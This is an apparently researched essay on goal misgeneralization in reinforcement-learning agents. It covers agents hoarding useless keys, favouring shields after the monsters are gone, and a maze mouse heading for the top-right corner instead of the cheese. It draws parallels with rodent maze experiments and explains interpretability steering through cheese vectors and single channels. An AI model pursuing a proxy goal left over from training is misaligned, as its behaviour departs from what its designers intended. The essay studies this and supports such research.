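Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a keys-and-chests game in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests, then tested it in mazes with the ratio reversed. Half of the keys were now useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. These detours delayed its reward, and a delayed reward counts for less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who rebuilt the game for their own experiments, also note that collecting every reachable key usually means long detours.

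Training could produce this because, when chests are plentiful, every key eventually leads to a reward, so the algorithm strengthens moves towards keys almost as if the keys themselves were rewarded. Langosco and colleagues add that the agent encounters reward-related events more often if keys count among them, which may make "collect keys" easier to learn than "open chests".

The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top-right corner of the picture. Occasionally the agent tried to reach these keys for the rest of the episode, leaving chests unopened. In training, it would rarely have carried many keys for long, as there was nearly always a chest to open, so a full row of keys in the corner was probably unfamiliar. This behaviour falls somewhere between a wrong goal and a lost skill, because the agent was still pursuing keys but could not tell a key in the maze from a picture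 of one it already had.

Shah and colleagues built an environment in which the agent's own success makes an object useless, so nobody has to edit the level. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for running into a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

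Some agents trained in episodes of only 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present for that long, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" worked nearly equally well. Shah and colleagues then let these agents run for 200 steps. The agents had often destroyed every monster after about 25 steps, but they kept favouring shields over apples.

To show that this was a leftover from training, Shah and colleagues compared them with agents trained in episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes. The 100-step and 200-step agents behaved almost identically, which suggests that some training time without monsters was enough. Once the monsters were dead, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random. That rate is a baseline, like the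 invisible coin in CoinRun, for how many shields an agent will walk into without seeking them.

The agents from the 25-step group picked up more than that, but they had not learned to always put shields first. Their behaviour lay between the intended policy and a fixed preference for shields, much as the n = 5 mouse's behaviour lies between following the cheese and going to the corner.

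## Which explanations fit an agent that carries on, and which experiments separate them?

When an agent carries on after researchers remove its target, different rules could produce the same moves. Five explanations are worth telling apart.

The agent may be place-seeking, heading for one location that it can reach from anywhere. It may follow a directional rule, such as "prefer up and right", and end up wherever those moves take it. It may be searching, going to where the target used to be and looking around in case it is still there. It may have a two-part policy that tracks the target when it is visible and otherwise goes to a default place. Finally, training never included an image without a target, so the agent's moves may be a by-product of the unfamiliar input and unrelated to what it pursued before.

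The table gives the prediction of each explanation in four tests. In the last two columns the target is missing as well.

| Explanation | Target removed | Target relocated | New start | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place-seeking | Goes to the old place and stays near it | Passes the target by and goes to the old place | Finds a new route to the old place | Takes a detour to the old place |
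| Directional rule | Makes its favoured moves until something blocks it | Reaches the target only if it lies on the way | Makes the same moves and ends up elsewhere | Makes the same moves and gets stuck or ends up elsewhere |
| Search | Goes to the old place, looks around it, later looks further away | Goes to the target if it is visible; otherwise tries the old place first | Finds a new route to the old place, then looks around | Takes a detour to the old place, then looks around |
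| Two-part policy | Goes to the default place | Goes to the target | Finds a new route to the default place | Takes a detour to the default place |
| Unfamiliar image | Moves erratically, or in a way that irrelevant changes to the image would alter | Behaves much as in training | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |

Removing the goal alone does little to separate these explanations, because most of them predict that the agent will go to roughly the same part of the maze. Changing the agent's starting position or the maze layout shows whether it follows a directional rule, but only moving the goal separates place-seeking from the two-part policy.

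The unfamiliar-image explanation is hard to test because it rules out few behaviours. One control is to make a task-irrelevant change to the image that is about as large as deleting the cheese, such as recolouring a few wall squares. If unfamiliar input sends the mouse to the top right, other unfamiliar input should disturb its route too. Skilled travel to the same region of many different mazes counts against this explanation.

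### Why a search needs a hidden target

Searching makes most sense when the target is hidden, as it is in the water maze, the animal research test most like goal removal. Richard Morris devised it in 1981. A rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface, and over several days it learns the platform's location from landmarks around the room. In a probe trial, the experimenter removes the platform and lets the rat swim, often for 60 seconds.

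The water looks the same with or without the platform, so the rat can discover that the platform is gone only by swimming over the spot and not touching it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the platform is in its usual place on 90% of trials and that a single pass over the area misses it half the time even when it is there. After one pass without contact, the chance that the platform is there is still 82%. After three it is 53%, and after five it is 22%. So a sensible searcher would circle the old spot for a while and then look elsewhere.

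None of this applies to the simulated mouse, which sees the whole maze at once and has no memory. A single image without a yellow patch is enough to show that there is no cheese, and the mouse cannot remember which squares it has checked. At a given square of a given maze, its move probabilities are the same at step 400 as at step 4. Once it has settled into a region, the share of time it spends there should therefore stay level, whereas an animal's search should fade.

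CoinRun falls between the two. The agent sees only the part of the level around it, so a coin may still lie ahead out of view, and carrying on to the right is reasonable until the end wall appears. But searching for the coin cannot explain why the agent went through the wall and kept going, because no coin ever lay beyond the wall in training.

### A worked example with ten forks

Suppose a mouse comes to ten forks in mazes without cheese. At each fork, the route to the top-right corner starts with a step up or right, and the mouse turns towards the corner every time. The less probable these turns are under the rival explanations, the more strongly they favour place-seeking. The following probabilities are invented.

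| Kind of policy | Corner route starts up or right | Corner route starts left or down |
|---|---|---|
| Place-seeker | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Directional rule | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Tracker with nothing to track | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two-part policy, default place in the corner | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the observed turns are under one explanation than under another. For independent turns, the ratios multiply. Ten turns towards the corner give

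$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.50}\right)^{10} \approx 613 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{10} \approx 1.7.$$

The turns therefore favour the place-seeker over the tracker by about 613 to 1, but over the directional rule by only 1.7 to 1. Ten more forks of the same kind would raise the second ratio to 2.9 to 1.

Now suppose the mouse comes to five forks where the route to the corner starts with a step left or down, and again it turns towards the corner every time. The ratio between the place-seeker and the directional rule for these five turns is

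$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.10}\right)^{5} \approx 77{,}000.$$

One fork of this kind separates the two explanations about as well as 42 ordinary forks. The maze in which Trim and Grayston's mouse went left with a probability of 96% was an attempt at such a fork, and more of them would have been useful.

A researcher multiplies these ratios by the odds they started from. Someone who began by thinking the tracker 100 times more likely than the place-seeker would, after the ten ordinary forks, favour the place-seeker by about 6 to 1. A single wrong turn among the ten would cut the ratio from 613 to about 32, because a place-seeker takes a wrong turn 5% of the time and an aimless tracker 50% of the time. The turns must also come from different mazes. Running the same frozen network through the same maze ten times only repeats one choice, which adds little evidence about the rule behind it.

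None of this rules out the two-part policy, which makes the same choices as the place-seeker in a maze without cheese. The likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 after fifteen forks, and more forks would not change it. A relocation test, which puts the cheese down a side branch, can separate them. A place-seeker turns towards the cheese perhaps 5% of the time, while a two-part policy does so 95% of the time. Each such turn favours the two-part policy by 19 to 1, and five in a row favour it by about 2.5 million to 1.

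The n = 5 network reached relocated cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that forced a choice, so it fits neither pure form. A two-part policy could still describe it, but the visibility of the cheese cannot determine which part is active, because the cheese was visible in all of those mazes. The switch would have to depend on something else, such as the cheese's distance from the corner.

### Rats that ran into the wall

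The psychologists Harvey Carr and John B. Watson faced the same problem with real rats in 1908. They used a maze whose straight alleys they could shorten or lengthen without changing the order of the turns. Rats that had learned the long version ran at full speed into the end wall of the shortened alley, and rats that had learned the short version tried to turn where the opening used to be, into what was now solid wall.

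Watson found that blind rats, rats without a sense of smell and rats without whiskers all learned a maze about as well as intact rats. He concluded that a trained rat ran the maze as a chain of movements, in which the muscle sensation from each movement triggered the next.

A chain of movements is even more rigid than a directional rule, since it fixes the length of each run as well as the direction. The simulated mouse cannot make the error of Carr and Watson's rats, which ran into the wall of a shortened corridor, because it has no record of the steps it has taken and a shorter corridor is only a different image to it. But the rats could still learn, unlike a frozen network. Once a rat had hit the wall, the old chain broke down and it learned the new distance. The CoinRun agent that jumped against a wall with the coin behind it could have kept jumping indefinitely.

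### Blocking the familiar route

The Berkeley psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats learned the layout of a maze rather than a string of movements. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) tested this in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* by removing the goal and changing the layout. Their rats learned to cross a round table, go through an alley and follow a bent path to a food-box. The experimenters then blocked the alley, removed the food-box and the old path, and added eighteen straight paths leading off the table, twelve of them full length.

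Three of the 56 rats made no choice. Of the other 53, 19 took the path that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food-box had been. If the rats had spread evenly over the twelve long paths, four or five would have taken each. Only 9% took the two paths nearest to the route they had practised, which counts against any theory that they had learned only that route. Still, 34 rats took a different path from those 19. Tolman and colleagues attributed this to too little training, but they did not test that explanation by training any rats for longer.

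A lamp, the only light in the room, stood six inches behind the food-box, so a rat heading for the lamp would have taken the same path. Tolman and colleagues replied that the light fell on that path at a different angle from the one the rats were used to, and that only five rats took the two neighbouring paths, where the angle was only slightly different. This is a good answer to the idea that the rats were responding to a familiar pattern of light, but a weaker one to the idea that they were running towards the lamp, since a rat doing that would avoid the neighbouring paths too. Moving the lamp to another part of the room would have separated the two explanations.

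### Starting from the opposite side

A simpler test uses a maze shaped like a plus sign. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) traces its history. During training, a rat always starts in the north arm and always finds food in the west arm. It could be learning to go to the west arm or to turn right at the centre, since both produce the same behaviour. For the probe trial, the experimenter starts the rat in the south arm. Researchers call a rat that turns right, into the east arm, a response learner, and one that turns left, into the west arm, a place learner.

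An earlier version of the test kept the rat's starting point the same and moved a single landmark, a reflective disc outside the maze, to the other side of the room. Most rats still made their usual turn. Goodman points out that a rat that follows a single landmark may have learned only to run towards it, which takes no knowledge of places. The same problem applies to Tolman's lamp. Later versions therefore put many objects around the room, left them in place, and moved the rat instead.

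Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression*, added a way to switch off part of the brain during the test. They trained rats from one start and gave them a probe trial after seven days, as *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes. Just before the probe trial, they injected either a dummy solution or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that briefly silences nearby tissue. According to Goodman's review of this and similar experiments, rats usually go to the place after limited training and make the practised turn after much more. Silencing the hippocampus makes them rely on the turn, and silencing part of the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, makes them go to the place.

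A rat that makes the practised turn on a probe trial may also know the place. The trial shows which rule controls its behaviour at that moment, but the other rule may still be intact. Similarly, a simulated mouse that walks past the cheese may still have learned to go to it.

The balance between the two rules also depends on the conditions. Goodman reports that rooms full of visible objects favour place learning, while bare rooms and stress favour turning. In water mazes, some rats start by using the turn and later switch to the place, the reverse of the usual order. After a decade of contradictory results, the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor response learners, and that more experiments to settle the question would be fruitless. His conclusion may also apply to whether a maze network's goal is "really" the cheese or the corner.

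The opposite-start test takes almost no work for a network without memory, because its output at a square is the same whether the mouse started there or walked there. Mini and colleagues made their arrow maps by placing the mouse on every free square in turn, which amounts to testing a new start from each one. However, squares far from the usual routes were rare in training, so strange behaviour there may be due to unfamiliarity.

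The word "response" can confuse readers who move between the two literatures. In another version of the water maze, the platform is visible and stays in one place during training, and then the experimenter moves it. Goodman explains that researchers call a rat a place learner if it swims to the old spot and a response learner if it follows the platform. Following a visible target therefore counts in rats as the more automatic habit, a simple link between seeing the target and approaching it, although in a maze agent it looks like the intended behaviour.

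### Measuring a search for something that is not there

The usual score for a probe trial is the share of time the animal spends in the quarter of the pool that used to contain the platform. An animal that swims everywhere equally would score 25%, so researchers take a higher score as evidence that it remembers where the platform was. Other scores are the time spent in a smaller circle around the platform's old position, the number of times the animal crosses that exact position, and its average distance from it.

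Maei, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2009), in *What is the most sensitive measure of water maze probe test performance?*, compared these four measures. They pooled more than 1,600 probe trials with mice, drew random samples from them to simulate thousands of experiments of different sizes, and counted how often each measure detected a difference between groups. Average distance detected differences most often at every sample size, whether the differences were large or small, probably because it uses every moment of the swim. A quadrant score gives the same result for an animal that stays close to the old spot and one that swims at the far edge of the same quadrant, and a count of crossings is zero for the many animals that never cross the exact spot.

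Nobody has reported this measure for cheese-free mazes, although a program could calculate it from any recorded run. Distance to the corner would be better measured along the maze's paths than in a straight line, since a mouse one wall away from the corner may have forty steps to go. The 25% baseline would not carry over, because a mouse that starts at the bottom left and moves at random would spend far less than a quarter of its time in the top-right quarter of a large maze. Running a random policy in the same mazes would give a fair baseline.

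The 25% figure can be misleading in the pool too, because an animal that circles along the wall visits all four quarters equally and scores 25% whatever it remembers. When David Wolfer and colleagues analysed a large set of water maze results in 1998, staying close to the wall accounted for almost half of the variation in the mice's scores, passive floating for about a fifth, and differences in spatial memory for only 13%.

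Measures that depend on a single moment are noisier still. In *Spatial memory*, Morris moved the platform every day, gave 20 rats one trial to learn its new location, and tested them without the platform after various delays. The pool had eight marked zones, so chance was 12.5%. After 15 seconds, the correct zone accounted for 36.0% of the time the rats spent in the zones. This share fell as the delay grew. It was still above chance at six hours, but by 24 hours it was 15.7%, which was not distinguishable from chance. The time a rat took to first cross the correct spot did not steadily worsen in the same way, and it was shortest after a half-hour delay. A rat can cross the correct spot early by accident, much as a CoinRun agent can run into a coin by accident.

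### Is a long search good memory or inflexibility?

A rat that keeps circling the spot where a platform used to be may remember the location well, or it may be failing to learn that the platform has gone. Researchers have scored almost identical behaviour both ways. In *Cytoplasmic FUS triggers early behavioral alterations linked to cortical neuronal hyperactivity*, mice swam without a platform 18 days after training, and the experimenters counted this trial as a test of memory. They then ran two more trials without the platform, at two-hour intervals, and counted these as tests of extinction, the fading of a learned behaviour that is no longer rewarded. In *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition Determines the Effectiveness of Different Extinction*, rats ran in a maze from which the experimenters had removed the food, and returning to the empty food well counted as perseveration, a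 failure to stop.

The timing of the search helps to tell these apart. Blokland, Geraerts and Been (2004), in *A detailed analysis of rats' spatial memory in a probe trial*, let rats swim for two minutes and divided the time into four half-minutes. The rats preferred the correct quadrant in all four, but the time they spent close to the exact spot fell. After further training, they spent the most time near the spot in the first half-minute, then less, at a steady level. We would expect an animal that remembers the spot and also registers that the platform is missing to search accurately at first and then more widely. The same animal would seem never to give up if we looked only at the quadrant score, which Blokland and colleagues warn may overestimate what a rat remembers.

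Experimenters can also keep a probe trial from teaching the animal to give up. Morris used a platform that stayed at the bottom of the pool for 60 seconds and then rose, so a rat that kept searching was eventually rewarded. Mixing probe trials with ordinary training may serve the same purpose. In *Intact spatial learning in Fmr1–/y, Syngap1+/–, and Grin2b+/– rat models*, rats had trials without a platform every other day for ten days, and their preference for the correct eighth of the pool kept rising.

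The frozen mouse can't forget or learn to stop, so its persistence isn't evidence of good memory or inflexibility. How long it stays in the corner doesn't measure stubbornness either, since the difference between staying for 400 steps and staying for ten may come down to a few percentage points in the probability of stepping away. The length of an animal's search is informative because the animal could have learned to stop.

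### Making the reward worthless

Another approach is to keep the maze the same and change the value of the reward. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and gave them another food whether or not they pressed it. They then made some rats ill after eating the pellets and others ill after eating the other food. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had developed an aversion to the pellets pressed it less than the others.

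No food arrived during this last test. If pressing still produced pellets, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that testing without the reward rules out this new learning. A drop in pressing must then come from two things the rat learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets make it ill. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it responds to the change in the reward's value and habitual if it doesn't. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the difference in terms of memory, saying that goal-directed actions depend on a representation of the goal and habits do not.

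In mazes, according to Goodman, devaluing the food reduces place-seeking but has relatively little effect on a practised turn. In one experiment, mice with long training in a plus-maze kept running for food that had made them ill, which looks like pure habit. When the same mice started from the opposite arm, they relied less on the practised turn. The familiar start seems to have kept the habit going, and changing the start was enough for the food's lower value to affect their behaviour.

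It is less certain that long practice turns actions into habits. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes the classic pattern, in which rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but ignore it after overtraining. It models this with a simulated agent whose food changes in value from 1 to −1. But the review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which extensive training produced no habit, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people. So a maze network's 200 million training steps don't by themselves justify calling its behaviour habitual.

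The devaluation test used on rats cannot work on the simulated mouse as it stands. The rat must learn something new about the food while away from the lever, but the mouse's network is frozen and has no such learning period. The mouse would fail the test whatever it had learned in training, so failure would not show that its behaviour was habitual.

To get round this, a researcher could briefly unfreeze the network, penalise it for touching cheese in a setting that requires no navigation, then freeze it again and run it in mazes without cheese. If it stopped going to the corner, its trips there might have depended on the value of cheese. But the same weights handle all its behaviour, so the penalty could also have damaged its navigation or made it move less. As a control, a second copy could receive the same penalty for some other object, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did with the other food.

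Alternatively, the designers could supply the current value of cheese as an extra input and vary it throughout training. The frozen network could then respond to a change in value, but only because training had rewarded it for doing so, which makes this a less demanding test than the rat's. The closest match to the rat would be an agent that predicts where its moves lead and looks up the value of each outcome separately. An experimenter could then change the value of one outcome without changing anything else. Psychologists call this kind of choice model-based, and *Devaluation and sequential decisions* tested people for it alongside devaluation. Participants were less likely to choose the option that led to a devalued outcome, even though they received no outcomes during the test.

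### Can behaviour aim at something that is not there?

If a mouse crosses a maze that contains no cheese, it is unclear whether "heading for the cheese" can correctly describe its behaviour. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who helped to found cybernetics, defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at reaching a certain relation, in space or time, to an object or event. A homing torpedo following a ship fits this definition well.

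In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that the goal-object may not exist. A cat crouching at a mousehole is waiting for a mouse even if the hole is empty, but it can't stand in a spatial relation to a mouse that isn't there. A goal-removal test deliberately creates this problem of the missing goal-object.

The problem arises for a mouse that goes to the corner because cheese is likely to be there, but not for one that seeks the corner itself, which exists with or without cheese. Describing the first mouse's behaviour as directed at whatever earned reward in the past doesn't help, although the same description works for the cat. Only cheese earned reward in training, so cheese would count as the goal of every network trained on it, even one that ignores cheese and always walks to the corner. The description would therefore miss the difference that the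 tests are meant to detect.

A better reply is that behaviour can be directed at something absent if the agent represents it. Tolman and colleagues give the example of someone who reads and believes a sign that there is bread in the kitchen, and so expects bread there whether or not there is any. They wanted to say the same of a rat without guessing at its thoughts, so they defined the expectation by a test. At first they considered saying that a rat expects food at a location if, when hungry, it runs down the path on which it was trained. They rejected this because a rat with only a habit would qualify. Under their revised definition, the rat expects food at the location if, when the trained path is blocked, it takes the path that points straight there. The 19 rats in their experiment met this condition although the food had gone.

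The revised definition excludes a practised route, but it still includes a rat that is drawn to the place without expecting food there. Devaluing the food can distinguish this rat from one that goes there because it expects food. Once the food is worthless, the rat that expects it should lose interest, while the rat drawn to the place itself should keep going. Goodman's finding that place-seeking in rats is sensitive to devaluation therefore supports the view that they represent the food as well as the location.

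Researchers cannot run that test on the frozen mouse. The remaining evidence is inside the network, where they can check whether the activity that normally tracks the cheese's position also appears at the corner when the maze has no cheese.

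## What happens inside the network when the target is absent?

Deleting the cheese changes a small patch of the picture, which changes thousands of numbers inside the network. By comparing these numbers with and without cheese, researchers have found where the network represents the cheese's position, and they can redirect the mouse without retraining the network. They know less about why the mouse goes to the top right.

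The network has fifteen convolutional layers. Each one passes small filters over the previous layer's output and produces a set of channels, which are grids of numbers that keep the rough layout of the maze. These numbers, called activations, change from picture to picture, while the network's weights stay fixed. Most research on this mouse concerns a point about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all.

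### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues put the mouse on its starting square and ran the network twice, once on a maze with cheese and once on the same maze without it. They recorded the activations halfway through the network and subtracted the second set from the first, which gave a list of 32,768 differences they call the cheese vector. Then they ran the mouse through the maze with the cheese in place. At every step, they subtracted the cheese vector from the current activations before the later layers used them.

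In symbols, let $A(m, c, s)$ be the activations when the maze has walls $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $s$. Let $s_0$ be the starting square, and let $\varnothing$ mean that there is no cheese. The cheese vector is

$$v = A(m, c, s_0) - A(m, \varnothing, s_0),$$

and the edited activations are

$$A'(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the vector and $\alpha = +1$ adds it.

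The team's earlier write-up illustrates this with an imaginary network with only two activations. On the starting square they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the cheese vector is (1, 1). If the mouse is later in the top-right corner and the activations are (0, 0), subtracting the vector changes them to (−1, −1).

On the starting square, subtracting the difference is equivalent to deleting the cheese, because the terms with cheese cancel and leave $A(m, \varnothing, s_0)$. On any other square, the team still subtracts the difference measured at the start, so the result can differ. Suppose deleting the cheese while the mouse was in the corner would have given (−1, 0). Subtraction gives (−1, −1) instead, and the mouse may behave differently.

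How often the two differ depends on how much the mouse's position changes the effect of the cheese. Halfway through the network, each activation still depends on only part of the picture, so the mouse's position can change the effect of the cheese only on activations that depend on both. We expect the two to differ most when the mouse is near the cheese, and little or not at all when they are far apart in a large maze.

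### What subtracting it does

Mini and colleagues tried the subtraction in 100 mazes. It substantially lowered the probability of a step towards the cheese at the decision square. In a few mazes the probability rose, but so slightly that the team attributed the rise to noise. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese, which was still in the picture, and headed for the top-right region, as it does in mazes without cheese.

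Any large disturbance might have made the mouse miss the cheese, so the team also tried adding random numbers of similar size to the activations. The random numbers made the policy somewhat incoherent, but the mouse could still navigate after the team subtracted the cheese vector.

Adding the vector had no effect on the probability of a step towards the cheese. Peli Grietzer suggested that this is because the vector affects whether the network registers cheese at one particular place. Subtracting the vector would then hide the cheese, but adding it would only repeat information the network already had.

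If this is right, a vector from one maze should work in any other maze that has cheese in the same place, whatever the walls look like. In the examples the team tried, the vector from one maze made the mouse ignore the cheese in a second maze with cheese at the same position, but did nothing in a third with cheese elsewhere. They estimate that the cheese has to be within about two squares of its original position for the vector to work.

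They also compared subtracting the vector with deleting the cheese by drawing arrow maps of the policy for each. In two of the mazes they show, the mouse behaved the same way in both cases. In a third it behaved differently, which they say happens in a few mazes. They conclude that hiding the cheese is a good approximation of what subtraction does, but not a full account of it.

A reader of the earlier write-up pointed out that the method could also show where in the network the mouse's moves are computed. Subtracting the difference between the pictures with and without the cheese from the input picture would just erase the cheese. Subtraction at later layers should have the same effect as long as the network is only decoding the picture. The layer where it stops having that effect would then be where the network starts to compute a route.

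### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector changed most visibly and found that channel 55 had positive activations at the cheese and negative ones elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. Setting the channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less inclined to go to the cheese, with no other effect that the team noticed. They identified eleven such channels by eye among the 128.

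A channel that tracks the cheese's position might also carry other information, such as details of nearby walls. To test this, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the eleven channels into its run on the first maze, and let the later layers finish the calculation. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

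Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and 11% when they matched. The cheese's position therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the effect at these squares.

The team also measured the average change in move probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes, and repeated the swap with eleven other channels picked at random:

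| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese positions differed. But even with the cheese in the same place, swapping these channels changed the probabilities more than swapping the other channels did, and the team admits that this is weaker support than they expected. They may have picked out channels that strongly influence the mouse in general. The result at decision squares is more informative than the average, because most squares lie in corridors where the cheese's position makes little difference to the best move.

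In individual mazes, the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were where it had been in the second maze. But when that position was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right. Real cheese far from that corner is also less likely to attract it.

### Does the network register cheese in the corner when there is none?

A mouse in a maze without cheese might go to the top right because the network treats that corner as if it contained cheese. Trim's suggestion that the network assumes cheese is in its usual place is one version of this explanation. We can partly check this explanation against what is known about channel 55.

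In a large maze with cheese at the bottom left, channel 55 is positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere, including at the top right. Each activation at this depth depends on only part of the image, so the cheese cannot affect the activations at the top right. Those activations therefore stay negative when a researcher deletes the cheese, and channel 55 does not start to mark the top-right corner as the cheese's position.

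This counts against the simplest kind of default, in which the network represents the missing cheese as though it were in the picture. It does not rule out a default that comes in later, such as a layer that favours the corner whenever the cheese-tracking channels are weak.

### Why Trim and Grayston missed these channels

Trim and Grayston looked for a channel that was active only at the cheese and did not find one. They saw channels that responded to walls, paths and corners in the first layer, and some that were active near the mouse in a slightly deeper layer. They suggested that the network might have learned to ignore the cheese because it always appeared in a similar place, or that the cheese might become recognisable only in deeper layers.

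The second explanation fits much better. Information in this network flows only forwards, and some later channels track the cheese, so the early layers must carry its position in some form, even if no single channel shows it.

A combination of channels can identify something that none of them identifies alone, just as yellow is easy to recognise in a colour picture but not in its red or green part. Trim and Grayston's own results support this. When they grouped the positions in the first layer by their values across all 64 channels, the grouping picked out the cheese.

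They then applied the same grouping to the layer that contains channel 55, and the result was hard to interpret. That isn't surprising, since grouping by all 128 channels mixes the eleven that visibly follow the cheese with 117 that don't. Mini and colleagues found the eleven by viewing one channel at a time while they moved the cheese.

### Steering the mouse with one number

If these channels carry the cheese's location to the later layers, editing them should send the mouse to a square the researchers choose. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to the chosen square, and leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the chosen square, even past real cheese.

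To measure the effect, they took the 100 cheese-free mazes described earlier, made each free square the destination in turn, and calculated that square's normalised path probability. In 13 by 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit (+1.0) to all eleven channels.

These probabilities are not success rates, but the gap between them compounds over many steps. If they held at every step of a 20-step path, the mouse would be about four times as likely to walk it without a wasted move after the eleven-channel edit.

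Steering worked less well for squares further from the path to the top-right corner, but on average it raised the score at every distance. When a reader of the earlier write-up asked about the largest mazes, a team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would get the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. The team had not yet run those statistics.

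Real cheese on the chosen square attracts the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the later layers must also get information about the cheese by routes that the team has not identified.

These experiments show that the network's mechanism for following cheese still works in a maze without cheese. It lacks only an input, which one artificial activation can supply. This fits the two-part policy described earlier better than it fits pure place-seeking. But the agent is still drawn to the top right when there is cheese, real or artificial, so the two parts compete rather than alternate.

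### What draws the mouse to the top right?

Mini and colleagues made a second vector to strengthen the pull of the corner. They edited a maze so that an open path reached further into the top right, ran the network on the edited and the original maze, and subtracted the original activations from the edited ones. (Their appendix describes the subtraction in this order, but the formula in their main text reverses it.)

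Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner at decision squares. In the maze where the unedited mouse settled towards the bottom right, the vector made it go to the extreme top right. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to head for the corner. When the team added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, each still had its usual effect.

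The researchers suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the top-right corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. If so, it is puzzling that subtracting the vector doesn't lower it. A simpler explanation is that this vector, like the cheese vector, changes what the network registers in the picture. Adding it would make the network respond as if there were an open path to the extreme top right. Subtracting it would have little effect because there was no such path to remove, just as adding the cheese vector has little effect when the network has already registered the cheese. On this reading, the vector strengthens the perceived features that attract the mouse to the corner, but does not reveal where in the network that attraction lies.

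In July 2023, a researcher following up this work studied the network's last convolutional layer. The researcher drew two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels that responded differently. The activations in channel 121 added up to 36.7 when the way was up and 1.9 when it was right. Other mazes showed the same pattern, so a high total seemed to mean "go up". Channel 73 did the same for "go right".

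In mazes like those used in training, these signals point to the cheese. The researcher selected 25-by-25 mazes in which channel 73 totalled more than 30 with the mouse on the decision square. When the cheese was in its usual region, it lay to the right and the mouse went right in 98% of cases. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but this led towards the cheese in only 33% of cases and towards the corner in 65%. The results for channel 121 and "up" were almost identical. The two sets of mazes also differed in the distance from the decision square to the cheese, which the researcher did not control for, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

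To check that channel 121 affects the mouse's moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse seldom needs to go up to reach cheese there, so a misleading "go up" signal should make it find the cheese less often. With the channel set to zero, the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. It found the cheese only with the channel set to zero in 15.7% of the mazes, and only with the channel unchanged in 3.5%. If the edit had done nothing, chance would have made these two percentages about equal.

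The choice of mazes favoured this result, because the cheese was at the bottom and weakening almost any upward push would have helped the mouse. The experiment therefore shows that channel 121 makes the mouse go up, but not that it represents the corner as a goal. There is better evidence for a link with the corner: when the signal does not point along the path to the cheese, it usually points along the path to the corner, even though both paths take different turns in every maze.

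Channels halfway through the network track the cheese wherever it is, but by the last convolutional layer, the direction signals often point to the corner instead. A mouse that walks past the cheese has therefore detected it, and the shift towards the corner happens somewhere between these layers. A next step would be to record channels 73 and 121 in mazes without cheese, where we would expect them to point towards the top right almost every time.

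### Is a cheese channel a motive or a belief?

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the earlier write-up objected that the channel might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and channel 55 changes in the same way.

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a particular place, which is the cheese's position whenever there is cheese. Channel 55 supplies that place, so editing it changes part of the motivation. Turner added that any motivation must eventually break down into steps that are not themselves motivations, so we should expect to find components inside one that seem only to represent where something is.

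The reader accepted this but thought the distinction between beliefs and values mattered for controlling more capable agents. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing one of its beliefs may have unpredictable effects, whereas changing its values might alter its behaviour more reliably. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give that sort of control, and said the main aim was to understand how learned motivations are built.

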